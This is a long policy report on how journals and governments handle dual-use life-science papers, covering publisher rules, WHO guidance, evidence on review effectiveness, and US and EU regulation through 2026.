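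This order limits how many people see a sensitive paper early on, and it lets the journal stop before sending the paper to reviewers. But when the editor-in-chief first considers the risk, nobody has tested the science. An antibody model that predicts badly is much less worrying than one that predicts well, and perhaps nobody outside the team knows yet which it is. The later discussion gives the editors a chance to change their minds.

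At ASM, the editor-in-chief examines a flagged paper and may refer it to a committee that, according to Gordon and colleagues, includes current and former members of the NSABB. PLOS may refer a paper to its Dual Use Committee, as it did with the horsepox manuscript. Springer reserves the right to seek expert advice and can order a separate peer review solely to assess the dual-use risk.

A standing committee can compare a new paper with its earlier cases, so it is more likely to treat authors consistently. But its members' expertise reflects those past cases. A group of virologists could judge whether the antibody model's predictions were biologically plausible, but they might not know how easily someone could retrain the model on a different virus. An editor who recruits advisers for each paper can choose people who do know, provided the editor realises that retraining is the right thing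 to ask about.

Editors may also struggle to find security advice. US policies and the NSABB offered guidance to scientists with federal funding or at institutions that received it, but a National Academies report, announced in *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017), found no established process for advising journal editors and others without such funding. The NSABB did review the H5N1 papers, but at the government's request. A journal with a less prominent case, or one based outside the United States, has to rely more on its editors' contacts.

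### The decision

On 13 January 2011, eight months before Fouchier described his H5N1 results in Malta, the NSABB brought together journal editors, US health and intelligence officials, and representatives of editors' associations to compare policies. Daniel Salsbury, the managing editor of *PNAS*, described the meeting in *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, published in *Science Editor*. The journals' policies gave editors four options: publish the paper unchanged, remove potentially harmful details, publish it with a commentary giving context, or reject it because the security risk is too high.

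To choose among these, editors weigh benefits against risks. Springer's policy is that the benefit to researchers, society or public health must outweigh any risk. PLOS will not publish if the risks outweigh the benefits. These rules would nearly always lead to the same decision if editors could measure both sides. When an editor cannot tell how large the risk is, Springer's wording favours holding the paper back until someone has shown enough benefit, while PLOS's favours publishing until someone has shown enough risk. Springer then softens its rule. It declines a paper where the risk outweighs the benefit, which is close to PLOS's test, and it expects this to happen "only very rarely" with papers that are otherwise fit to publish. It also recognises the widespread view that openness helps society notice and defend against threats.

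Such a test gives little guidance on a paper like the antibody model. The model's benefit depends on whether vaccine developers would use its predictions, and its risk depends on whether the predictions prove accurate in a laboratory and whether a malicious person could act on them. As Gronvall warned, these outcomes are hard to predict, so two careful editors could apply the same test to the same paper and disagree.

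The mildest response is to publish an editorial with the paper. The Microbiology Society may print one explaining why it published a paper, and Alberts did much the same for the milk study. Editors then have to give their reasons in public, where others can challenge them. But an editorial doesn't reduce what an attacker could learn, and it may draw attention to the paper. By February 2023, ASM's journals had published papers with accompanying editorials but had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns.

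Publishing a paper with details removed is harder to arrange, as the H5N1 dispute showed. The dual-use policies of Springer, PLOS and the Microbiology Society include no procedure for giving approved readers the removed details, so an editor who wanted to publish the antibody paper but restrict the model weights would have to improvise one.

Authors who disagree with a decision can usually appeal. At the Microbiology Society, all appeals go to the editor-in-chief, who will already have helped make the decision if the paper raised a dual-use concern. Society staff cannot overrule the editors' decision, because they have full authority over the scientific content of their journals.

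### After a rejection

The editors at the 2011 meeting also discussed where their responsibility ends. If a journal rejects a paper as too dangerous, the authors can send it elsewhere, as Evans's team apparently did with the horsepox manuscript. Some participants wondered whether an editor should warn the next journal, but they left this to be settled case by case. Many thought it unwise to contact the authors' institution unless they suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

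Confidentiality rules still make such a warning awkward. Elsevier's undated *Publishing ethics* guidelines let an editor share limited information with other journals and institutions in exceptional circumstances, when necessary to investigate suspected ethical breaches. PLOS may share submissions with other publishers and journals to support integrity checks and ethics investigations. Both provisions suit cases of fraud, but a dangerous paper may involve no misconduct, so an editor who wanted to warn a colleague about one would have to stretch the definition of an integrity problem.

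### After publication

Sometimes a journal learns of the danger only after publishing the paper. Springer may then correct, retract or remove the material. PLOS commits to minimising the risk in line with prevailing guidelines, and in serious cases it may contact the authors' institution, which goes further than many editors thought wise in 2011.

Corrections and retractions are poorly suited to hazardous papers. Journals use them mainly to warn readers that something in a paper is wrong, but a hazardous paper may be entirely correct. The Microbiology Society, for example, retracts papers for major problems such as proven plagiarism, but it keeps published articles on its site, unaltered as far as possible, and links the retraction notice to the original. Retracting a hazardous paper this way would leave it online for anyone to read and might draw attention to it. Removing the paper would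 at least make it harder to find.

Checking before publication also takes less work. Casadevall, Clark and Fang (2024), in *The changing roles of scientific journals*, cite an audit at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* in which staff needed about six hours to resolve each problematic image after publication, compared with 30 minutes before. The audit covered duplicated images, which a journal can correct at any time. Delay does more harm when the concern is a security risk, because nobody can take back what people have already downloaded.

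### How the written policies compare

| Publisher and date | What triggers a review | What authors declare | Who assesses or decides | Standard | Are models, code or data named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, undated | Information that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat | Regulatory status where rules exist, with approving authority and reference number | The publisher, with expert advice or a separate dual-use peer review if needed | Benefits must outweigh risks | No |
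| *Science* and *PNAS*, as Science Editor described them in 2011 | Authors' own identification of a concern | Whether the work may be dual-use research of concern | Security experts may comment | None given in the 2011 account | Not in the 2011 account |
| ASM journals, American Society for Microbiology checklist of July 2022 and Gordon and colleagues, February 2023 | Keywords, select agents and eight questions, mostly about experiments | Older instructions, undated, referred authors to the select-agent list and NSABB criteria | Editor-in-chief, possibly with a committee | None on the checklist | Code and algorithms, only as things to make available |
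| PLOS, undated | Check at submission, or a concern from an editor or reviewer | Whether the study is subject to consideration as dual-use research of concern, and who approved it | PLOS, possibly after an assessment by its Dual Use Committee | No publication if risks outweigh benefits | Not in the dual-use section |
| Microbiology Society, undated | Authors' disclosure | Any potential dual-use or gain-of-function implications | Handling editor and editor-in-chief, with a board specialist and possible outside advice | None stated | Not in the biosecurity section |
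| Elsevier, *Publishing ethics*, undated | Any potential ethical issue that a reviewer notices | Varies, because journals may add their own rules | The journal's editor | Left to the editor, within journal policy and the law | Research data, under general data-access rules |

The entry for *Science* and *PNAS* is 15 years old, and either journal may have changed its rules since. *PNAS* published a policy on sensitive material as early as 2003. Several other policies are undated, so authors can't easily tell when a rule took effect or whether it has changed. An archived copy of PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* shows that *PLOS ONE* had a section on dual-use research by January 2017, a year before it published the horsepox paper.

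Elsevier works differently from the others. Its guidelines for editors and reviewers do not mention dual-use research by name. Elsevier makes the editor solely responsible for publication decisions and expects reviewers to report potential ethical issues of any kind. Individual journals often have more detailed procedures, generally in their guides for authors, so two teams submitting similar work to different Elsevier journals could be asked different questions.

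Elsevier, Wiley, Springer, Taylor & Francis and Sage now account for more than half of the world's scientific publishing, according to Casadevall and colleagues, so the wording of their policies affects the most papers. Springer's policy is general enough to include the antibody model, because it covers any "information" that someone could directly misapply, in biology or other fields such as chemistry and nuclear science. An editor could reasonably treat model weights as information. But the policy leaves the editor to make that connection and gives authors no reason to mention that they plan to release weights with the paper.

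### Bodies that advise editors

Editors who want outside help with an ethical problem often turn to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). PLOS, ASM and the Microbiology Society belong to it, and Elsevier offers its editors membership. COPE publishes guides to good practice, runs courses and holds a forum where members can discuss difficult cases. The Microbiology Society lists COPE's ten core practices, including those on authorship, misconduct, competing interests and peer review. None is specifically about dual-use research, though the one on "ethical oversight" could include it.

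An editor could ask COPE's forum how to handle the antibody paper fairly. COPE would not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release, because, as PLOS tells dissatisfied authors, it looks at procedural issues and does not intervene in editorial decisions.

The Council of Science Editors has addressed dual-use research more directly in its white paper on publication integrity, which Science Editor recommended as a resource in 2011 and cited for a definition of the term.

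The Microbiology Society follows the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) on overlapping publications and uses the World Association of Medical Editors' (WAME) definition of editorial independence. For dual-use research, it instead refers its authors to WHO guidance, while PLOS follows standards set by national and public agencies. Springer's dual-use policy cites no outside guidance.

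Representatives of COPE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors attended the 2011 meeting, where participants considered a single policy for all journals and agreed almost unanimously that it would be problematic. Salsbury did not record their reasons. Possible reasons are that journals cover different fields and work under different national laws, and that a common policy would need the precise definition of dangerous information that the 2003 signatories had failed to find. The main argument for a single policy is that separate policies let authors take a rejected paper to a less demanding journal.

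The participants agreed more easily on good practice. They favoured training editors, putting checkboxes on reviewers' forms, consulting outside security experts and explaining dual-use concerns to authors. The NSABB also recommended that every journal state its policy clearly in its information for authors.

### WHO's guidance and the 2025 meeting

The World Health Organization has since become the main international forum for this discussion. Its voluntary *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is for governments, research institutions, funders and others, and includes a checklist to help publishers and editors strengthen their oversight. In its 2026 answers, WHO adds that people should manage risks throughout a research project and revisit their plans when new data or unexpected findings appear.

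This implies that a journal should not treat its decision at submission as final. If the antibody team added a second virus to its model during revision, for instance, the editor would have good reason to repeat the dual-use review. WHO's guidance for editors and publishers sets no threshold for declining a paper, which leaves the hardest decision to the journal.

On 30 September 2025, WHO brought together representatives of major scientific publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. The participants compared three kinds of practice that also appear in the policies above: author declarations, expert review, and referral of difficult papers to more senior people.

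Participants found that they did not all define dual-use research in the same way. Some researchers were unaware of the issue, and risk assessment was becoming more complex, partly because of new technologies such as AI. Participants also described the conflict between reproducibility and preventing misuse that the 2003 statement had left unresolved, and worried about routes to publication that bypass journals.

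The meeting concluded that publishers need more consistent ways of assessing risk, more expertise in emerging fields, and better education for researchers. It also called for stronger management of sensitive data and code, and for publishers, editors and WHO to keep working together.

This goes further on consistency than the 2011 meeting did, although the two positions are compatible. Journals could agree to ask authors the same questions and assess the answers in the same way, but still make their own decisions. A journal that received a paper another had rejected would then be more likely to notice the same problem. The conclusion about data and code would require more rewriting of policies, because the dual-use policies of Springer and PLOS mention neither.

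WHO has started on the education part with a standalone online course that introduces the main concepts and works through case studies. The course takes about three hours, requires no prior knowledge and includes publishers among its intended audience, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO online course*. It may help an editor recognise that the antibody model needs a closer look, but the editor would still need to find someone who could assess it.

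## What is known about how well journal review works?

Nobody has tested whether journal review stops people from misusing biology. Researchers have mostly counted journals with a written policy, manuscripts that raised a concern, and papers that editors rejected, all of which are easy to count. Many of these counts are more than ten years old, and some of the most useful come from a publisher reporting on itself.

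### Journals with a written policy

In a 2011 survey, Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 (39 percent) replied. About 12 of those (7.7 percent) had a written dual-use policy. Holtcamp reports that nine of the journals that replied (5.8 percent) had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. Editors who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the share with a policy among all 400 may have been lower. If none of the journals that didn't reply had one, the share was 3 percent.

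Some editors did not understand the question. One had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another appeared to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Editors like these can't reliably say how many dual-use manuscripts they have received, so the 5.8 percent partly reflects how aware editors are of dual-use research.

Valles and Bernacchi (2014), in *Do Latin American Scientific Journals Follow Dual-Use Review Policies?*, avoided the problem of missing replies by searching journals' published instructions for authors and referees. They searched those of 216 life-science journals from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico for three terms: biosecurity, biological weapons, and dual-use research of concern. They found no dual-use review policy at any of the journals, although some had rules on plagiarism, authorship and the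 care of laboratory animals. The method would miss a journal whose editors checked for misuse informally, and perhaps one whose policy used other words.

In a newer audit, Hurst and Bobier used citation rankings to pick out top journals and then looked at their editorial policies. Roughly half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22 percent of the AI journals. The difference between this result and the earlier figure of 8 percent for life-science journals doesn't show that policies have spread, because Resnik's team sampled at random, while Hurst and Bobier looked at the top of the field, where *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* had committed to security review in 2003. The low figure for AI journals is partly unsurprising, since most AI papers have nothing to do with pathogens. But the team with the antibody model could send its paper to either kind of journal, and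 an AI journal would be less likely to have a rule that applied.

A written policy also shows little about how editors apply it. In 2010 an NSABB working group surveyed selected journals and publishing organisations online. Casadevall, in *NSABB Journal Review Policies WG Update*, described the results as "anecdotal, not systematic" and reported that practices varied. A few years later, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observed that research funders and others had adopted risk–benefit reviews but had said little publicly about how they carried them out.

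### How often editors reject a paper

Editors rarely reject a paper because of how it might be misused. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had rejected a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. This was probably the 2012 study by Patrone, Resnik and Chin, which *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* cites for much the same conclusion. As of 2023, the American Society for Microbiology had still not rejected a paper for this reason.

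Nightingale describes two exceptions in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, a 2015 letter responding to that account. At a 2008 meeting, Nightingale recalled, one editor said her journal had rejected two manuscripts because it could not resolve its security concerns. One was about a way to confuse tests for smallpox virus. Its author refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction, and another journal later published it. The other modelled airborne anthrax attacks, so it was computational work like Wein and Liu's milk study. Nightingale does not report what happened to it.

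Both accounts can be true. The editor at the meeting may not have taken part in the study, and the phrase "on biosecurity grounds alone" excludes rejections that also had other grounds. An editor who is uneasy about a manuscript can often find a scientific weakness in it too, and would then have no reason to record the rejection as a security matter.

Rejections are a poor measure of review because an editor who persuades the authors to remove a worrying passage has arguably done a better job than one whose rejection sends the paper to another journal. Nobody knows how often this happens. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that no one collects figures across journals on papers that editors rejected or modified over dual-use concerns. Journals also may not make the changes that reviewers recommend. When the NSABB approved the 2005 paper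 on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, it also suggested changes to the text. *Science* printed an editorial alongside the paper but did not make the changes.

### Four manuscripts in 10,000

The most useful count of manuscripts comes from ASM. In March 2017, its publishing ethics manager told the National Academies that 0.04 percent of the manuscripts submitted each year to nine of its journals mentioned DURC agents, the pathogens and toxins covered by US policy on dual-use research of concern. The journals rejected none of these manuscripts solely for dual-use reasons. Resnik's survey doesn't yield a comparable rate because it counted the journals that had seen dual-use manuscripts, not how many each had seen.

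The ASM figure counts papers that name a listed pathogen, which is not the same as counting dangerous papers. A routine paper on treating anthrax would count if it named the bacterium, while the antibody model would not count if its virus was missing from the list. The figure is also surprisingly low for a group of journals that specialise in microbes. It may include only manuscripts that staff picked out for a closer look, in which case it is closer to the share of manuscripts flagged.

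People disagree about what such low numbers mean. The NSABB, for example, reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. According to the National Academies, this suggested to some observers that there was no significant problem, and to others that nobody was identifying the problematic research.

A low rate of flagging doesn't by itself show how many dangerous manuscripts editors miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 4 submissions flagged in every 10,000 are dangerous. Those 4 could be the only dangerous ones, or editors could be catching just one in ten, in which case another 36 go through without anyone asking about misuse.

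One way to find out which is right would be to re-examine manuscripts that editors had passed. If editors missed as many dangerous papers as they caught, a team would need to read about 7,500 unflagged manuscripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous paper. It would be easier to send journals invented manuscripts with a known problem and count how many they noticed, but this would mean deceiving editors and wasting reviewers' time. No published study appears to have done either.

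A 2026 review by Gene Godbold and colleagues gives some support to the view that dangerous papers are rare. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) reports that of roughly 20,000 PubMed papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, only 15 describe experiments that meet the US government's criteria for the dangerous kind. That is 7.5 in 10,000, close to the ASM figure, though the similarity may be a coincidence because the two counts use different definitions and different sets of papers. Most of the research that uses the phrase does not involve infectious microbes. But the post's full title adds that most dangerous research is not called gain of function, so a search for the phrase would have missed it.

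The rate depends on the method used to measure it. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to scan preprint abstracts. Their results imply a rate of roughly 100 in 10,000, but they did not have people check the flagged abstracts on a large scale.

The most likely explanation for the low rate of recorded concerns is that alarming papers are rare in traditional pathogen research, where the triggers for concern are familiar and specialists read the manuscripts. The low rate is much less reassuring for computational work, because a system that screens for the names of listed pathogens would flag few AI models even if many warranted concern.

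### The MDAR checklist

Editors might catch more dual-use risks if authors told them more about their work. The Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) framework, a checklist that journals piloted from 2017 to 2019, required life-science authors to disclose in a free-text box any dual-use oversight of their work.

Greene and colleagues (2023) criticised this arrangement. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, the box had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risks, and it left all the reporting to authors at the time of publication. The antibody team could truthfully write that a university committee had approved its project, but the editor still wouldn't know whether the committee had discussed the model weights or had only confirmed that the team kept no live virus.

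Separate questions would help, such as who carried out the assessment, which kinds of misuse they considered and what the team changed as a result. Editors could then compare answers across papers, and researchers could later study them. A free-text box lets authors describe an unusual risk that the form's designers did not foresee, but it doesn't help them recognise that risk in the first place.

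A newer standard covers a narrower group of experiments in more detail. EBSA's *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026) summarises a *PLOS Biology* paper in which Etienne Decroly, Jonathan Ewbank and colleagues urge scientists to adopt MIHCLE, a reporting standard for work in laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. They also want journals and reviewers to be more active gatekeepers. MIHCLE could make it easier to see how a laboratory controlled its risks, but a team that works only on computers would have nothing to report under it.

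### The HKU5 dispute

Disputes over a published paper often confuse the risk of accidents with the risk of misuse. Biosafety measures aim to prevent accidents that expose laboratory workers or the public to a pathogen, while biosecurity measures aim to keep materials and information away from people who would misuse them. A journal has some control over information, but it receives a manuscript too late to prevent accidents in the experiments.

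In February 2025 *Cell* published a study of a bat coronavirus, HKU5-CoV-2, by Shi Zhengli and colleagues, some of them at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. They reported that the virus could enter human cells through ACE2, the receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses. The virologists Ian Lipkin and Ralph Baric objected in the *New York Times* that the team had worked with live virus under precautions too weak for a pathogen that might infect people. The team had said in the paper that the virus bound to human ACE2 much less strongly than the COVID-19 virus does, and that people should not exaggerate the risk of its emergence in humans.

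Lipkin and Baric objected on biosafety grounds, and their argument holds whether or not the findings would help an attacker. The findings have an obvious public health use, since people who monitor bat viruses need to know which ones can infect human cells. The team's reply about weak binding is relevant to both accidents and misuse, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about precautions, because a laboratory has to choose its precautions before it knows how well a new virus infects human cells.

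If *Cell* had refused the paper, it would have withheld both the data and the warning without changing the laboratory's practices. A refusal might have discouraged other teams from cutting corners, but only if they knew the reason for it. When a complaint is about biosafety, a journal can do more good by asking how the researchers contained the virus and publishing the answer. If the complaint were about biosecurity, the editor would need to ask what a reader could do with the results.

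In an earlier dispute at ASM, in 2014, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson questioned why the society's *Journal of Virology* had published a paper on mutations in an H7N1 influenza virus associated with its spread through the air between ferrets. The five members of the society's dual-use committee replied in *The Decision to Publish an Avian H7N1 Influenza Virus Gain-of-Function Experiment* (Dermody, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014), and the same five wrote the 2015 account of how ASM reviews such papers. They know the process better than any outsider, and publishing their reasons let readers argue with them. But much of what outsiders know about ASM's review system, the best documented of its kind, comes from the people who run it.

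In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) thought that the wider debate had largely moved from biosecurity to biosafety over the previous decade. They also concluded that the dual-use label had failed to identify clearly which research needed extra scrutiny. This makes old cases harder to use as evidence about journal review, because a critic who calls a paper dangerous may be objecting to something the editor could not have prevented.

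### What no study has measured

Evidence on whether reviewers agree is mostly anecdotal. At the National Academies' April 2025 workshop, James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience described the review of a report he had written with Microsoft. The report showed that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of the screening software that synthesis companies use. He said reviewers' views on what was safe to publish varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because authors in this position tend to keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

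Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein language models, had the opposite experience. The experts his company consulted before releasing a model agreed fairly easily, and he thought this might be because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones. If he is right, a journal could get more consistent advice by asking a narrower question. But reviewers who agree because they were all told to ignore hypothetical risks may miss the risks that matter with a new kind of AI model.

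Both men were describing a single company's consultation, and neither case was an ordinary journal review. *Limiting open science?* describes review at research institutions as highly subjective and dependent on each reviewer's risk tolerance, experience and training. No study has given the same manuscripts to several journal reviewers independently and measured how often they reached the same verdict. In the closest measurement, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, rather than human reviewers, score the same abstracts three times. Its agreement with itself ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across 17 criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On nine of the criteria, agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

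Papers that are never submitted are even harder to count. A 2009 National Academies survey invited 10,000 life scientists to answer questions about security, and 1,570 did. Some said they had dropped projects, ended collaborations or withheld results because of dual-use concerns, many of them well before the publication stage. Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* notes that more scientists reported doing so than the committee had expected. With a response rate of 15.7 percent, the survey can't show how common this was among scientists in general. It also didn't establish whether the withheld work was dangerous or whether journ policies influenced the decisions. Journal records wouldn't show whether a policy had discouraged hazardous work or frightened people away from useful vaccine research.

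The largest gap in the evidence is how much harm journal review prevents. If a journal withholds a method and no attack follows, the journal may have stopped one, or there may never have been an attacker. Researchers can't settle the question by experiment either. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make model-designed proteins to test whether they would work as weapons.

Later evidence sometimes changes a judgement about risk. In 2013 researchers in California announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic details because no antidote was known. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins worked against its toxin. The decision was reasonable given what the researchers knew, but it probably prevented much less harm than they had feared.

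## What can governments require of authors and publishers?

Most law on hazardous biology applies to the people who do the research. A government can classify information, require a licence to export it, control who may possess a dangerous pathogen and attach conditions to grants. A researcher who ignores these rules may lose funding or face prosecution. In the United States, some rules on research are requirements, some are only guidance, and some apply only to federally funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. Journals normally decide for themselves whether to accept a manuscript, ask for cuts or consult a security expert.

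### Directive 189 and the limits on censorship

In the early 1980s the US government used export control rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Physics Today reported that several professional societies protested and a few began a kind of self-censorship. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Because of this policy, officials later had to choose between classifying the H5N1 papers and allowing them to be published freely.

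The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Otherwise the government may not restrict how scientists report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes" (White House (1985)).

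Critics quickly noticed that last phrase, which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called a loophole because export control law is itself a statute. Universities read it more generously. A handout prepared for an association of research universities (COGR, 2001) described fundamental research at universities as entirely excluded from export controls. Restrictions on unclassified work returned after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2008 the Defense Department had to tell its own agencies to stop imposing them, as FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* recounts.

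Directive 189 restrains federal agencies. It does not give authors a right to be published in a journal, and a private sponsor can still forbid publication by contract. A later president could also withdraw the directive.

The US Constitution protects publishers more firmly. Courts presume that a government order blocking publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But in the nearest precedent for a dangerous scientific paper, a federal judge in 1979 temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it. The government dropped the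 case after a newspaper printed similar material.

Congress has not passed such a law for biology. It is a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction if you intend them to be used for violence, but an ordinary scientific author does not intend that. Officials who wanted to stop the H5N1 papers would therefore have had a weak case in court, which helps explain why they made a request instead.

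### What the US policies of 2012 to 2024 required

Grant conditions avoid much of this difficulty because researchers accept them in return for money. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), issued during the H5N1 dispute, made federal agencies responsible for review. If ordinary precautions were not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily, or it could classify the work or withdraw the money. A companion policy in 2014 required federally funded institutions to set up review committees and write plans for managing the risks. In 2017 a third document added a review of proposals for work likely to create potential pandemic pathogens.

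The Biden administration merged and widened all three in May 2024. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applied to funding agencies, the institutions they supported and the lead scientists on each project. It divided research into two categories:

- Category 1 was DURC with a listed pathogen or toxin and at least one of nine expected outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment.
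- Category 2 was research expected to create, use or transfer a PEPP, or an extinct pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

For either category, the institution's review committee had to draft a plan for how the team would do the experiments and communicate the results. No experiment could proceed until the funding agency approved the plan, and the lead scientist then had to follow it whenever the team shared results, including before publication. If the committee thought withholding the research was the only workable precaution, it could consult the agency. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) had a section on weighing the risks and benefits of communication. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for its other life-science research too.

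The policy placed no duties on journals. It did move part of the publication decision to before the research began, but a plan written that early has to be based on guesses about the results. A strict promise to withhold results would also have been hard to reconcile with Directive 189, under which agencies are supposed to use classification for that purpose.

The 2024 policy left oversight of in silico research voluntary. It encouraged institutions to review computational models that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin, whoever funded the work, and to consider how to share the results and datasets responsibly. This went further than the government's advisers, the NSABB, had recommended. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports that the NSABB had proposed only that officials keep assessing the risks and benefits of in silico work.

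The team with the antibody model could therefore have asked its university for a review, but nobody could have penalised it for skipping one. Its model might not have met the description anyway, because predicting which mutations escape antibodies is a more limited task than designing a whole pathogen.

### Executive Order 14292 and the policy that followed

Institutions had prepared for the new rules to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order criticized the previous administration's oversight as insufficient and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The National Academies say the order rescinded the 2024 policy, whereas the Congressional Research Service says it required the policy to be revised or replaced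 within 120 days. Under the second description, institutions could reasonably be unsure which rules applied in the meantime.

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the White House to miss the deadline. The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, came out on 28 July, more than ten months late.

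*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and its three predecessors. It replaces the terms DURC and PEPP with "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research on a biological agent meets this definition if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims for, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. The outcomes are similar to those in earlier lists, but the policy no longer includes a list of pathogens. Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund work that could *potentially* fit the definition only after an independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not. They also may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

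An information hazard can count as one of the negative consequences, so reviewers may consider what readers would learn from a paper as well as what might escape from a laboratory. The precautions in a project's plan can include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript.

Under the policy, journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter review for individual manuscripts, but neither is required. If a journal tells authors to identify such work in their cover letters, however, authors covered by the policy must describe their precautions, any limits on information that their funding requires, and the status of their institution's review. A journal can therefore create a duty for these authors by adding an instruction. A researcher or institution that breaches the policy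 can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, so authors have a much stronger reason to answer carefully than they would with an ordinary submission form.

Purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, is prohibited only if an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. If the antibody team asked for federal money to build the variants its model predicted and test whether they escaped antibodies, it would need to assess that proposal as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. If it only released the model, it would break no rule, even though other people could then attempt the same experiment. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the combination of AI and biology without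 banning its use in hazardous projects. According to Walsh and Gronvall, an earlier presidential memorandum directed officials to write guidance on computational research by April 2026. The July policy doesn't mention that guidance.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. This approach can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, such as horsepox, but it leaves more to judgement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended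 to impede publication.

In late 2026, agencies had still not issued detailed instructions for much of the policy. One section gives them 120 days to do so and another gives them 180, which puts the deadline at either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH adopted the earlier date. Its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, was still advising institutions to watch for agency guidance. Privately funded research also remains largely outside the policy. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and officials acknowledge that they would need further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research,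 as Jones Day (2026) noted on 17 November.

### Export control and other countries' rules

Export controls can apply even to authors without government grants. They cover technology and software as well as physical goods, so emailing a file abroad can count as an export. The US rules exclude published information, and also manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that someone sends to a journal intending to make them public. These rules would have given a US author in Fouchier's position a much clearer answer to the question that he and the Dutch government took to court. The July 2026 policy does not change them.

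The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed items, including the technology needed to develop or produce certain pathogens. It exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge without a specific practical aim. A submitted manuscript is not yet public, so before publication an author may have to rely on the research exemption. That exemption fits the antibody model less well than it fits a study of how a virus evolves, because the team built the model partly to help vaccine developers.

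A trained model could count as software or technology under the EU rules, but the biological part of the control list centres on pathogens, toxins and equipment. A regulator would have to show that the model's weights were technology needed to make one of these. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may be destined for a biological weapon. This power works best when the recipient is known, which is not the case for a public download.

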